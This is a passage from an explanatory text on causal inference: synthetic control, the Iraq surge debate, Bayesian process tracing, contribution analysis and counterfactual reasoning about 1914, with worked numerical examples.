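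Elliott defended the original count, and Pape answered in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. The database had grown to 174 case studies by the third edition of the original work, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007). More cases can't resolve this disagreement, because each side would apply its own definition of success to the new cases.

### Comparing changes over time

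With a numerical outcome, such as sales or deaths, that someone has recorded for years, an analyst can compare changes instead of final results. This method is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in the affected group) − (change in the unaffected group).

In November 1988 California voters passed Proposition 99, which raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and paid for a large anti-smoking campaign. Before then, Californians bought 22.5 fewer packs per person each year than the national average, and ten years later they bought 40.4 fewer. The difference-in-differences estimate of the programme's effect is the growth in that gap, 17.9 packs.

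Subtracting the earlier gap removes any constant difference between California and the rest of the country. But the estimate is right only if sales in both places would have changed by the same amount without the programme, which is called the parallel-trends assumption. Analysts can check whether the trends were parallel before the programme began, but not whether they would have stayed parallel without it, because nobody can observe what California's sales would have been.

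The gap in cigarette sales between California and other states was already widening before California's tobacco control programme began. *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, by Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, compares California with 38 states that had no comparable programme. According to its figures, Californians bought 5.7 fewer packs per person than people in those states in 1975, 16.4 fewer in 1980 and 24.1 fewer in 1988. Difference-in-differences applied to 1980 and 1988 would therefore credit the programme with a drop of 7.7 packs before it existed.

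### Building a better comparison

In 2010 Abadie and his co-authors dealt with this by building a synthetic control, a weighted mix of unaffected states that resembled California before 1989. They began with the other 49 states and removed four that had started their own programmes and seven that had raised cigarette taxes sharply, which left the 38. A computer then chose weights, none negative and together adding up to one, so that the mix came as close as possible to California's earlier cigarette sales and to predictors of smoking, such as cigarette prices and the share of young people.

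Only Colorado, Connecticut, Montana, Nevada and Utah received any weight. In 1988 this synthetic California bought 91.6 packs per person and the real one 90.1, and the two had also been within a pack of each other in 1975 and 1980. The estimated effect in a later year *t* is

effect<sub>t</sub> = Y<sub>California,t</sub> − Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>j</sub>Y<sub>j,t</sub>,

where Y is packs sold per person and w<sub>j</sub> is the weight on state *j*. By 2000 real Californians were buying about 26 fewer packs a year than synthetic ones. The simple comparison with the national average gave 17.9 for about the same period. One likely reason for the lower figure is that the national average includes states that copied California.

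With this method, analysts can guard against bias by setting the weights before they look at what happened after the policy. They can also tell when no good comparison exists, because no mix of states will fit the earlier years. Abadie and colleagues advise against using the method in such a case. The method still assumes that the policy didn't affect the comparison states. If tobacco companies had responded to Proposition 99 by advertising less in Nevada, sales there would no longer be a reliable guide to what California's would have been without the policy.

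### How few comparisons are too few?

A gap of 26 packs could still be a coincidence, since other states' sales also drift away from those of their synthetic versions. To see how unusual California was, the researchers built a synthetic version of each of the 38 other states and pretended that state had adopted the programme instead, an imaginary policy called a placebo. The p-value is the share of all 39 states, California included, with a result at least as extreme as California's.

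This p-value can't be lower than 1/(J + 1), where J is the number of comparison states, however large the programme's real effect. If the programme did nothing and all J + 1 states, including California, were equally likely to have the most extreme result, California's chance of ranking first would be 1/(J + 1).

With 38 comparison states, the smallest possible p-value is 1/39, or about 2.6%. *The Synthetic Control Method in Stata* reworks the same data and ranks states by how much worse the fit became after 1989. California ranks first, so its p-value is 1/39. Excluding the states with a poor fit before 1989 leaves 19 comparison states and raises the p-value to 1/20, or 5%.

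When an analyst compares an AI company that adopted a safety policy with three that didn't, the adopter has a 25% chance of coming first even if the policy had no effect, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.25. Reaching the customary 5% would take 19 comparison companies, which is more than there are at the front of the industry.

The minimum applies only to this ranking test. Suppose three companies' accident rates never change by more than 2% a year, and a fourth company's rate halves after it adopts a new policy. Most people would not attribute that drop to luck, but they would be relying on a belief about how much accident rates usually vary, which they should state and defend.

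Analysts with few comparison units can also test a false start date. The same reworking of the California data used 1985 as the programme's start. California diverged modestly from its synthetic version from 1985 to 1988, and much more after the real programme started. The larger divergence is reassuring about the main result, but the earlier one suggests that the synthetic version did not remove all of California's drift before the programme.

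### Why violence fell in Iraq in 2007

In January 2007 President George W. Bush announced that he would send about 30,000 more American soldiers to Iraq. Under a new commander, General David Petraeus, troops moved out of large bases into small posts among the population. American military deaths fell from 126 in May to 23 in December, and civilian deaths fell from more than 1,700 a month to about 500. Many people attributed the decline to this "surge".

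Others credited the Awakening, in which Sunni Arab tribes and insurgents turned against their former ally al-Qaida in Iraq. The United States paid these fighters, later known as the Sons of Iraq, about $300 a month each. Some writers thought violence between Sunnis and Shiites had subsided once the two groups no longer lived side by side. Still others thought the surge and the Awakening had each depended on the other.

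*Testing the Surge*, a 2012 paper by Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro, compares what happened in different parts of Iraq at different times during the war. It uses military records of 193,264 violent incidents, each with a date and place, and interviews with 70 officers who had served there. Some analysts had held that little could be learned about causes from a single war, but the paper argues that this is true only if one treats Iraq as a single case.

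The burnout explanation fit the evidence poorly. Much of the violence had been in Anbar, which was almost entirely Sunni and so had no mixed neighbourhoods to separate. In Baghdad, Shiite militias that had taken over a mixed district went on to attack the Sunni district next to it, and they still had plenty of Sunni territory to attack when the violence fell.

To judge whether the Awakening could have succeeded without the surge, Biddle and colleagues looked at four attempts by Sunni groups to change sides between 2004 and 2006. All four collapsed. In one, al-Qaida killed almost half of the founding elders within about two months. The comparison is close to Mill's method of difference, since similar groups made a similar choice and the later ones had American protection. It also has that method's weakness, because much else in Iraq had changed by 2007 and could help explain the different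 outcome.

The hardest question was whether the surge would have been enough without the Awakening. If so, violence in an area should already have been falling quickly before the Sons of Iraq appeared there. If the surge and the Awakening depended on each other, the decline should have sped up afterwards. The researchers knew when the Sons of Iraq had formed in 38 areas, and compared the trend in violence in the three months before with that in the three months after.

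The decline became steeper in 24 of the 38 areas. On average, violence fell each month by 2.5% of an area's peak level before the Sons of Iraq formed and by 5.8% afterwards. The researchers judged that the evidence clearly supported the surge alone as the explanation in only three areas and was ambiguous in the other 11. They concluded that both the surge and the Awakening had been necessary. They estimated that if the earlier, slower decline had continued, violence would have been no lower when the extra troops left in July 2008 than in mid-2006.

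The count of 24 out of 38 is weaker evidence than it sounds. If each area's trend were as likely to improve as to worsen, 24 or more would improve about 7% of the time. The size of the change is more persuasive, and so is the trend's reversal in all 19 areas where violence was still rising when the Sons of Iraq formed. But violence was falling across most of Iraq by late 2007, so it might have fallen in many of those areas anyway.

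A comparison with areas that never had Sons of Iraq would have helped to settle this, but there were none among the 38. Hagan, Kaiser and colleagues made this criticism in 2013 in *Assessing the Synergy Thesis in Iraq*. They also argued that violence was already declining in eight of the 24 areas that supported the theory, and that without those eight the share of supporting areas falls from 63% to 42%. Biddle and his co-authors answered that their critics had re-examined only the supporting areas, so the share could only go down. Biddle's team had tried every interval from one month to twelve, and violence always fell faster on average after the Sons of Iraq formed.

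Hagan and colleagues gave more credit to a cease-fire that the Shiite leader Muqtada al-Sadr declared at the end of August 2007. Civilian deaths fell by nearly half from August to September. But a single attack in August had killed more than 500 people in a region where al-Sadr had no fighters. Excluding that attack, deaths fell by 591 from July to August and by 462 from August to September, so the decline began before the cease-fire.

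People also disagreed about why al-Sadr declared the cease-fire. If he feared the reinforced American army, the cease-fire was one way the surge worked. If he was reacting to fighting among Shiites, it was a confounder. Nobody has reliable evidence of his motives. Because the cease-fire was national, comparing districts can't fully separate its effect from those of other causes.

Jon Lindsay and Austin Long, who had both worked in Anbar, objected in the same exchange that the province had turned against al-Qaida before the surge, and that the extra troops were therefore unnecessary. Biddle and his co-authors replied that Anbar already had five times as many troops per person as Baghdad. But they admitted that they could not tell whether the extra troops or the new methods had mattered more, because nobody had recorded how units behaved across the country.

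Minkov and Tikuisis (2017), in *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq*, went further and called the surge unnecessary because violence had generally peaked before it began. But a peak alone doesn't show that a lasting decline had started. In the 38 areas, violence still averaged 97% of its late-2006 level when the Sons of Iraq formed. The evidence is therefore strongest against the burnout explanation and against giving the surge all the credit. It is less clear whether the extra troops were needed.

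Researchers may also be able to compare smaller units within other one-off strategies, if the strategy reached those units to different degrees or at different times and someone kept records for each. For example, trade studies of chip controls compare restricted products with unrestricted ones, and some studies of protests compare places where rain kept people at home with places that stayed dry.

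The 38 districts are not independent cases, because insurgents driven out of one can move to the next, which makes the first look better and the second worse. And if the surge had calmed every district equally, for instance by convincing insurgent leaders that they would lose, a comparison between districts would have shown no effect.

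## How does process tracing test causes within a single case?

Researchers studying the surge could compare 38 areas of Iraq. Many strategies can't be divided that way, but an analyst can still use letters, minutes, accounts and memories to trace how one event led to the next within a single case. Political scientists call this process tracing. Like a detective, the analyst lists the possible explanations, works out what evidence each would have left, and looks for it.

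In an invented case, a government bans the export of certain machine tools, and a chip factory in a rival country opens a year late. Did the ban cause the delay?

### From a claim to a list of traces

The analyst starts by stating the hypothesis and its serious rivals. If the hypothesis is that a ban delayed a factory, good rivals include "the bank stopped lending" and "the builders hit soft ground", because the analyst can imagine what would have happened if either were true. "The ban did not cause the delay" is a poor rival, because a factory can be late for many reasons and each leaves different evidence.

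Next, the researcher writes out the steps of each explanation. If the ban was responsible, officials refused an export licence, the supplier cancelled the order, the engineers couldn't find a substitute in time, and the managers postponed the opening. If money was the problem, the bank held back an instalment, the owners stopped paying contractors, and work on the site slowed.

Each step should leave traces, such as a letter refusing a licence, a refunded deposit in the supplier's accounts after a cancelled order, or complaints and lawsuits from unpaid contractors. Dates are especially useful. If the managers postponed the opening in March and the government announced the ban in June, the ban can't be the reason for the delay unless the managers knew it was coming.

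The analyst should then search for evidence of the rival explanations as thoroughly as for the favoured one. Someone who reads only the licensing ministry's files will find plenty of refused licences and no record of unpaid contractors. The search may also turn up an unlisted explanation, such as a strike. The analyst can add it, but then has to reassess all the earlier evidence in light of it. An explanation devised to fit the known facts will fit them, so it helps to look for a further trace that it implies and that nobody has yet checked.

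Finally the analyst weighs what turned up and what didn't.

### Four kinds of test

In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera named four ways that evidence can test a hypothesis. Another political scientist, Andrew Bennett, later sorted these tests by whether a hypothesis must pass the test to survive and whether passing is enough to establish it. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier explains the tests with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse vanishes and its trainer, John Straker, dies from a blow to the head.

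A straw-in-the-wind test makes a hypothesis slightly more or less plausible. In the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", the racehorse trainer John Straker has a bill in his pocket for expensive women's clothing that his wife knows nothing about. He may have had a mistress and money troubles, which would give him a motive for making the horse lose, but the bill alone doesn't prove it.

A hoop test is one that a hypothesis must pass to remain plausible. For example, a murder suspect must have been in the right city on the night of the murder. Having been there is only weak evidence of guilt, because many other people were there too, but a suspect who was elsewhere has an almost complete defence.

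Passing a smoking-gun test, by contrast, strongly supports a hypothesis, while failing it weakens the hypothesis only slightly. A suspect found standing over the body with a smoking gun is probably guilty, but most murderers aren't found that way, so the lack of such evidence does little to clear a suspect. A doubly decisive test can both confirm one explanation and rule out the others, as when a bank camera films the robber's face, which incriminates one person and clears everyone else.

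Collier warns against treating these categories rigidly, and likelihood ratios show why. Let *p* be the chance of finding a piece of evidence if the hypothesis is true, and *q* the chance if the rival is true. Finding it multiplies the odds by *p*/*q*. Looking for it and not finding it multiplies them by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). For the late factory, an analyst might judge the chances like this:

| Evidence | Kind of test | Chance if the ban caused the delay | Chance if something else did | Ratio if found | Ratio if missing |
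|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A local newspaper mentions a shortage of foreign machines | Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.45 | 1.33 | 0.73 |
| The factory's books show an order for a banned machine | Hoop | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.58 | 0.125 |
| Board minutes give the missing machine as the reason for postponing | Smoking gun | 0.30 | 0.03 | 10 | 0.72 |
| A full daily site log puts most of the lost weeks down to the missing machine | Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.03 | 32 | 0.05 |

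Suppose the analyst starts from even odds that the ban caused the delay. Finding the order in the books raises the odds to 1.58 to 1, a probability of 61%. If the board minutes turn up as well, the odds rise to 15.8 to 1, or about 94%. With the same evidence, a more sceptical colleague who started at 1 to 4 would reach about 4 to 1, or 80%. The gap between them would shrink from 30 percentage points to 14.

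If the books show no such order, the hypothesis fails its hoop test, and even odds fall to 1 to 8, a probability of 11%. The hypothesis is still possible, because the factory might have bought through a middleman. According to Collier's summary of the tests, such a failure eliminates the hypothesis, but that would be true only if the order were certain to appear in the books. If the damning minutes then turned up, the odds would rise to 1.25 to 1, and the analyst should look for the middleman.

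Failing to find the minutes would lower a 50% probability only to 42%, because most boards don't record their reasons so plainly. Weak evidence can add up, though. Six independent pieces of evidence like the newspaper story, all supporting the same explanation, would raise a 50% probability to 85%.

The same clue can be weak or strong depending on what else the analyst knows. The stable dog "did nothing" on the night the horse disappeared, which suggests that it knew the intruder. Collier counts this as a straw in the wind. Suppose the dog stays quiet for 90% of people it knows. If it also stays quiet for half of strangers, its silence is only 1.8 times as likely with a familiar intruder as with a stranger. If it barks at 95% of strangers, the ratio is 18, and the clue is close to a smoking gun.

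### Lost records and repeated stories

If records were lost at random, failing to find a document is weaker evidence against a hypothesis, but finding one is still as informative. Suppose a fire destroyed half of the factory's order books at random. The chance of finding the order is then 0.475 if the ban caused the delay and 0.30 if it didn't. Failing to find it has a likelihood ratio of 0.525/0.70, or 0.75, which lowers a 50% probability that the ban caused the delay to 43%. With complete records, it would have fallen to 11%. Finding the order would be as strong evidence as before, because the fire halved both chances.

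Records are often not lost at random. A ministry proud of its ban may keep the files that show it working and throw out the others. A favourable file is then likely to survive even if the ban mostly failed, so its likelihood ratio should be closer to 1 than its contents suggest. An analyst should find out who kept the archive before relying on it.

Repeated stories cause the opposite problem, because the analyst may count the same evidence twice. A witness who only repeats another adds nothing, as with the newspaper articles that all quoted one leaked memo, but often the overlap is only partial. Suppose one engineer blames the missing machine, with a ratio of 4, and a second engineer agrees. Starting from 50%, counting both statements in full raises the probability to 94%, while counting only the first raises it to 80%. To find the right figure in between, the analyst has to estimate how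 likely the second statement was *given that the first had been made*, both if the story is true and if it is false. If the two engineers talk often, the second might agree 90% of the time when the story is true and 75% when it is false. That gives a ratio of 1.2, which raises the probability from 80% to 83%.

Another difficulty is that a further step can always be added between any two. For example, a phone call, a meeting and a lawyer's letter came between the refused licence and the cancelled order. A sensible rule is to stop when more detail is unlikely to change the odds enough to justify the effort. It also helps to check the weakest step first. If an explanation has five steps, each independently 90% likely to be true, the whole chain is only 59% likely. But disproving a step rules out only that route, and the ban might have delayed the factory in another way, for instance by frightening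 off investors.

Even firm evidence that every step happened doesn't show that each caused the next. *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case* (2026) examines how evidence from inside a case can establish a single causal link. To judge what caused the supplier's cancellation, one would want to know whether the supplier was already trying to get out of the contract. An email from the week before the refusal, promising delivery on time, would be good evidence that it wasn't.

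### A tax reform in Chile

The most detailed published example concerns a tax break for Chilean shareholders, all from the richest 0.5% of the population. During the 2005 presidential campaign, the right-wing candidate, Joaquín Lavín, blamed the centre-left government for the country's inequality. President Ricardo Lagos responded by challenging the right-wing parties to help abolish the tax break within 24 hours. Those parties held a majority in the Senate and had always defended the tax break, but they voted to end it.

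The political scientist Tasha Fairfield conducted 216 interviews in Chile and concluded in 2013 that the challenge had forced the right to act. Her original study used the four tests. In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) reanalyzed the evidence numerically.

They compare the challenge with three rival explanations. The first is that Chile's stable institutions encouraged the parties to cooperate. The second is that the right was following the interests of the typical voter, as some economic models predict. The third is that the right's wealthy supporters no longer cared about the tax break, because a 1998 reform had closed it to newcomers and the shares that qualified for it were dwindling. The table gives the likelihood ratios in favour of the challenge over each rival.

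| Evidence | Against institutions | Against typical voter | Against dwindling shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right had resisted the same change several times since 1990 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 |
| Lagos and a finance official credited the challenge | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Talks with business about ending the tax break had failed after 2001 | 400 | 400 | 1,000 |
| An adviser to the right said its legislators feared losing votes | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
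| A newspaper close to the right reported that Lavín's advisers saw a trap | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| A right-wing deputy said the party gave way to protect its candidate | 1,000 | about 800 | 1,000 |

For example, they put the chance of seeing the right's past resistance at 20% if the challenge was decisive, and at 0.02% if institutions were, because the institutions had been the same all along and had never produced agreement. They put it at 10% if the dwindling shares were decisive, since the shares might well have lost their importance only after 2001. The adviser's remark about votes doesn't help distinguish the challenge from the typical-voter theory, because both involve fear of the voters.

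Lagos had an interest in taking the credit. Fairfield and Charman handle interested witnesses by treating the statement itself as the evidence and estimating how likely the witness was to make it if it were false. They gave Lagos a 60% chance of making his claim if the challenge mattered and a 6% chance if it didn't, a ratio of 10. The 6% reflects their trust in the people Fairfield interviewed. A reader who thinks politicians claim credit more freely might prefer 30%, which would cut the ratio to 2. The right-wing deputy's admission was embarrassing, so they gave him only a 5% chance of making it even if it was true. But they thought it a thousand times less likely if institutions or the dwindling shares explained the vote, which made it one of their strongest pieces of evidence. Another deputy told Fairfield that Lavín had simply agreed with the proposal. They put the chance of hearing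 this at about half whichever explanation was right, so it didn't favor any of them.

They also avoided counting repeated accounts as independent evidence. They counted Lagos and the finance official as one witness, because people in the same government would have talked the matter over, and three articles in the same newspaper as one report.

Multiplied together, the ratios favour the challenge over its closest rival, the typical-voter theory, by more than 300 billion to one. A reader who initially gave the challenge about a three-in-a-million chance of being right would be 97% sure of it after the first four pieces of evidence.

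Nobody should be that sure of anything in politics. The figure is so large partly because the pair used 1,000 as their standard ratio for strong evidence, and multiplying several such ratios gives a huge number. When they took the evidence in a different order, which should make no difference, some results at first differed by several orders of magnitude, and they had to adjust the numbers until the two versions matched. The figure is unreliable, but the conclusion held when they divided most of the ratios by 50. The evidence still multiplied the reader's starting odds in favor of the challenge over its closest rival by about 10,000.

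The calculation also assumes that exactly one of the four explanations is true, but some could be true in combination. Perhaps the challenge worked only because the tax break had already lost much of its value. Fairfield and Charman acknowledge that such combinations are possible but leave them out to keep the example manageable. Such a combination is surely more probable than one in 300 billion, so most of the remaining doubt concerns explanations missing from the list.

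The exercise did change how much some of the evidence counted. The 2013 study had treated the government's testimony as strong support and the earlier failures to abolish the tax break as weak support. When the evidence was compared against concrete rival explanations, the testimony became the least informative of the six pieces of evidence, and the earlier failures became strong evidence against at least two of the three rivals.

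### Rivals that overlap

Zaks criticised this style of process tracing in *Updating Bayesian(s)* (2020), and later applied it to an invented murder to show how easily it can go wrong. The suspects are Adam and Bertrand. A witness saw Adam's car near the scene. A receipt puts Bertrand in a distant restaurant half an hour before someone found the body, and a voicemail shows that he had asked the victim to come to an office nearby. The hypotheses are that Adam did it alone, that Bertrand did it alone, and that Bertrand lured the victim there for Adam to kill. With equal prior odds and modest-looking probabilities, the method gives a 92% chance that the two colluded, although no evidence connects them.

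The example is a fair warning, but much of the 92% comes from the starting odds. A murder by two conspirators is presumably rarer than a murder by one person. If collusion starts out a tenth as likely as either suspect acting alone, and everything else stays the same, the 92% drops to 54%. The list also omits the possibility that a third person was the killer.

Zaks's more basic worry was that Bayes's rule needs mutually exclusive hypotheses, while real causes often work together. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield replied in *Understanding Bayesianism* that explanations can share causes and still be mutually exclusive. For example, only one of "Adam alone", "Bertrand alone" and "both together" can be true. For the factory, an analyst could distinguish four possibilities: only the ban caused the delay, only the bank did, either would have been enough alone, or both were needed.

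That answers the logical objection, but the work grows quickly with the number of causes. Three possible causes already make seven combinations, without counting the ways they might interact. The same evidence also often fits more than one combination. Board minutes that mention the missing machine fit both "only the ban" and "it took both". To tell those two explanations apart, the analyst would need to know whether the loan would have run out even if the machine had arrived.

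### Numbers that nobody measured

Nobody has counted how often boards write frank minutes, so the 0.30 and 0.03 are guesses. *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* cautions that no one can specify such probabilities unambiguously. Defenders of using numbers reply that an analyst who calls a document "strong evidence" is also guessing, only less visibly. That is true, but a numerical guess is easier to mistake for a measurement.

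One remedy is to report a range. If the chance of such minutes appearing when something else caused the delay could be from 3% to 15%, the ratio for the minutes is between 10 and 2. The 94% reached earlier then becomes a range from 76% to 94%. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) formalises this idea and includes a worst case, which uses the assumption most favourable to the rival explanation. It argues that the earlier debate never dealt with the root problem of specifying how probable a researcher's observations are under each hypothesis.

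Explicit numbers also let others check a conclusion. *Bayesian reasoning for qualitative replication analysis* (Fairfield and Charman, 2025) examined 56 articles in two environmental politics journals. Only ten included some effort to test rival explanations against concrete evidence, and none assessed which explanation made the evidence more probable.

For example, a conservative Australian government refused to ratify the Kyoto climate treaty and pointed out that the United States had stayed out. This fits the theory that countries hold back when others won't do their share. But a government friendly to business might have used the same excuse anyway, so this is fairly weak evidence for the theory. After Labor won the 2007 election, it ratified the treaty even though the United States had not. That is surprising if the theory is right, but easy to understand if domestic politics drove the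 decision.

Fairfield and Charman then re-examined a 2020 study of why large oil companies support moderate climate policies. The study had concluded that the companies expected a carbon price to help them sell gas in place of coal, and were probably not hedging against harsher rules. The pair judged that three pieces of evidence favoured the gas explanation by about 2.5 to 1, 2 to 1 and 5 to 1, which multiply to 25 to 1. But four of the companies had also backed an American carbon tax in a package that would have replaced some federal regulation and, in its initial form, shielded them from lawsuits. Fairfield and Charman thought this favoured hedging by about 16 to 1.

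The evidence as a whole therefore favours the gas explanation by only about 1.6 to 1. Fairfield and Charman had started at 4 to 1 for hedging because of earlier research, and they ended at 2.5 to 1, so the probability of hedging fell from 80% to 72%. They don't present this result as final, but the exercise shows that the disagreement is largely about the carbon tax package, where the original study had found no compelling evidence of hedging.

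We don't yet know whether independent analysts would choose similar weights. Fairfield and Charman suggest that a panel of experts should agree on the background facts, judge the evidence separately, and only then compare their judgments, but they don't report having run one. A related result from intelligence analysis is mildly encouraging. When trained raters scored invented intelligence reports against official standards of reasoning, individual ratings were unreliable but pooled ratings were good, although at least three raters seemed to be necessary. People may find it harder to agree on likelihood ratios than on the quality of reports, though. A panel can also agree and be wrong, particularly if all its members come from the same school of thought.

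### Adding data from other cases

The political scientists Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs have tried to justify some of these numbers better by combining evidence from within cases with data across many cases. They draw a diagram with arrows linking suspected causes and effects, then use both kinds of evidence to update their beliefs about the whole diagram at once.

As a simplified example, suppose that records exist for several hundred factories that applied for licences for foreign machines. Officials refused some of them, and 60% of those opened late, compared with 30% of similar factories that got their licences. If a refusal never makes a factory open sooner, half of the late openings among the refused factories would have happened anyway. An analyst looking at one of these late factories therefore has reason to start from even odds that the refusal caused the delay.

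The analyst then searches the factory's emails. Emails showing engineers desperately looking for a substitute machine would turn up 90% of the time if the refusal caused the delay and 20% of the time if it didn't. Finding them has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 (90% / 20%), which raises the probability that the refusal caused the delay from 50% to 82%.

Data from many cases can also expose a badly chosen likelihood ratio, which a single case can't easily do. If the figures above are right, similar emails should appear in about 55 of every 100 refused factories that opened late. If researchers check 100 of them and find emails in only 30, either the refused factories differed from the others in some way that made them late, or the emails are less informative than the analyst thought.

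Humphreys and Jacobs also question the habit of looking only at the steps between cause and effect. A surrounding condition may be more informative than those steps. For example, if the factory had a spare machine in its warehouse, the refusal could hardly have delayed it, so the analyst does not need to read the emails.

When a strategy is the first of its kind, the analyst has no large set of similar cases to count. They can sometimes borrow a figure for one step, such as how often firms find substitutes for a banned part, but will still have to use judgement for the rest.

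### How evaluators use the method

Evaluators of aid programmes and public policies also use process tracing, often alongside contribution analysis, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne proposed around 2000. Mayne's starting point was that a programme is usually one influence among several, and that its managers can rarely prove it produced a result alone. An evaluator can still build a reasoned case that it contributed.

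The evaluator begins with a theory of change, an account of how the activities should lead to the result and what could go wrong at each step. The evaluator then gathers the existing evidence, writes the story it supports, and looks for weak points, which critics of the programme can help find. The next step is to collect more evidence on those weak points and revise the story. Mayne thought it reasonable to claim that the programme contributed to the result if the theory was plausible, the programme carried out its activities, the expected steps took place, and the evaluator had accounted for the other main influences.

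Contribution analysis is easier to carry out than working out a full set of likelihood ratios, and it suits a programme with many partners. But its standard is also easier to meet. If a charity trains judges and the courts later speed up, each expected step may have happened even though a new computer system caused nearly all of the improvement. Listing the computers as "another influence" doesn't settle how much the training mattered. In 2014 Barbara Befani and John Mayne proposed combining contribution analysis with process tracing, so that evaluators would test each step of a contribution story with evidence that could distinguish it from rival explanations.

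Neither method measures the size of an effect very well. *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a guide for evaluators from the International Institute for Environment and Development, states that process tracing can show how and why a cause produced an effect but can't estimate an intervention's net effect. Frank board minutes might convince everyone that the export ban delayed the factory by a year. But if the bank was about to stop lending, and that alone would have delayed it by ten months, the ban's net effect was only two months. To find that out, an evaluator has to work out what would have happened if the machine had arrived.

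## Can we know what would have happened otherwise?

*Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (Fearon, 1991) argues that people who make claims about causes can't avoid speculating about what did not happen. Asking when the factory would have opened if its machine had arrived can sound like such speculation. The paper quotes an opposing view from the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who wrote that "a historian should never deal in speculations about what did not happen".

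Fearon says an analyst who can't run an experiment has only two ways to show that one event caused another. One is to imagine that the first event had not happened and ask whether the second would still have followed. The other is to find real cases where the first event was absent. Statisticians count "degrees of freedom" as the number of cases, minus the number of suspected causes, minus one. With one war and one suspected cause, that comes to −1, so the analyst has to add cases, real or imagined.

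Even with real cases, we have to imagine what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a survey finds that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to vote for Ronald Reagan in 1984. To conclude that party loyalty caused this, we must believe that a particular Republican would have been less likely to vote for Reagan as a Democrat, and only random assignment makes such a belief safe.

People often make counterfactual claims without noticing. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, the psychologist recalls that after the Soviet Union fell, American conservatives said Reagan had won the Cold War, while liberals said the Soviet economy was collapsing anyway. Both sounded like statements of fact, but both depended on what would have happened if Reagan had lost the 1980 election. The political scientist Jack Levy notes that leaders also use such claims to defend their policies, describing the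 disasters they say any other choice would have brought.

Fearon gave no firm answer on whether arguments about imagined cases are reliable, but asked scholars to make them explicit and defend them.

### Six tests for an imagined history

In 1996 Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging such arguments. A good test case is the claim that the First World War would not have happened if Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, had survived his visit to Sarajevo on 28 June 1914. That morning one of a group of assassins threw a bomb at his car, missing him but wounding others. Later his driver, whom nobody had told about a change of route, took a wrong turn and stopped close to another of the assassins, Gavrilo Princip, who shot the archduke.

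Tetlock and Belkin's first criterion is clarity about what changes and what result would follow. The Sarajevo claim is clear about the change but not about the result, because "no First World War" could mean no general war that summer or none for a generation.

They also wanted the imagined world to differ from the real one as little as possible. The claim meets this standard very well, because it only requires the driver to go straight on.

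The steps of the argument must also be consistent with each other and with the imagined change. In a well-known case of inconsistency, the economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the United States would have grown almost as fast without railways, partly because people might have developed motor vehicles sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a country able to build motor vehicles would also have been able to build railways.

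The Sarajevo claim has a similar weakness. People usually argue that the murder gave Austria-Hungary an excuse to attack Serbia, where the assassins had got their weapons. But even if the driver had gone straight on, the bomb had already gone off and the police had caught the man who threw it, so Austria-Hungary might have used that failed attempt as its excuse. Imagining that the whole visit was cancelled avoids this problem but changes more of history.

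The argument should also fit well-supported theories, and historians disagree on this point. Some hold that rival alliances, and war plans that rewarded whoever attacked first, had made Europe so unstable that any spark would have started a major war. Those theories explain why a small war would spread, but they don't imply that another spark would have come that summer.

A claim about what would have happened should also fit statistical patterns. From 1905 to 1913, the great powers went through at least four serious crises, two over Morocco, one over Bosnia, and one over the Balkan Wars, without a general war. If each crisis had a 50% chance of causing one, they would have escaped all four only 6% of the time. At a 20% chance each, they would have escaped 41% of the time. This supports the view that a typical crisis would have passed, though we can't tell from four cases whether the danger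 was growing.

The last criterion is that the argument should imply something else that researchers can check. If Austria-Hungary went to war because of the murder, its earlier papers should show that it had other plans. A foreign ministry memorandum finished four days before the murder at least partly confirms this, as it proposed to deal with Serbia through diplomacy and new alliances. But Austria-Hungary had already threatened Serbia with force in an ultimatum over Albania in October 1913, and Serbia had backed down. The murder may therefore explain why Austria-Hungary insisted on war in 1914, though not why it was willing to issue an ultimatum.

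We can therefore be fairly confident that there would have been no general war in the summer of 1914, but not that there would never have been one.

These criteria are more useful for rejecting careless arguments than for choosing between careful ones, since two incompatible accounts may both meet them. The preference for small changes also favours some causes over others. It is easy to imagine a driver taking another road, but hard to imagine a government not adopting a major policy unless we also remove its reasons for adopting it. Those reasons may have affected the outcome in other ways.

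### Would history have returned to the same course?

Even if Franz Ferdinand's survival had prevented a war in 1914, another crisis might have started one in 1916. Scholars call this a second-order counterfactual because it concerns what would have happened after the first change.

Suppose that without the murder, the chance of a general war had been 10% a year. The chance of war within ten years would then have been 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. Since war did follow the murder, the murder raised the chance of war within a year by 90 percentage points, but within ten years by only about 35. If the yearly risk had been 2%, the ten-year increase would have been about 82 points. So the size of the effect depends on how far ahead one looks and on the yearly risk of war one assumes without the murder.

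A war that began after 1914 would have been different, because Russia was rearming and expected to finish in 1917. A stronger Russia might have deterred Germany, or Germany might have attacked before Russia finished rearming. Delaying an event can matter a great deal, even if it was likely to happen eventually.

It is hard to judge a strategy's effect when other events could have led to the same outcome. The founders of an AI company may claim replaceability, saying that someone else would have built the same technology anyway. Similarly, a rival who loses one supplier may find another a year later. An evaluator should therefore say when the effect is expected to appear and list the events that could have cancelled it by then.

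### The probability of necessity

Suppose researchers could rerun history thousands of times in a perfect experiment. They find that a strategy succeeds 60% of the time, and that the same goal is reached about 40% of the time without it. A government then uses the strategy and succeeds. How likely is it that the government would have failed without the strategy?

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this chance the probability of necessity and show that even a perfect experiment usually gives only a range for it. To see why, sort 100 attempts by whether each would succeed with the strategy and whether it would succeed without it, and let *b* be the number that would succeed either way.

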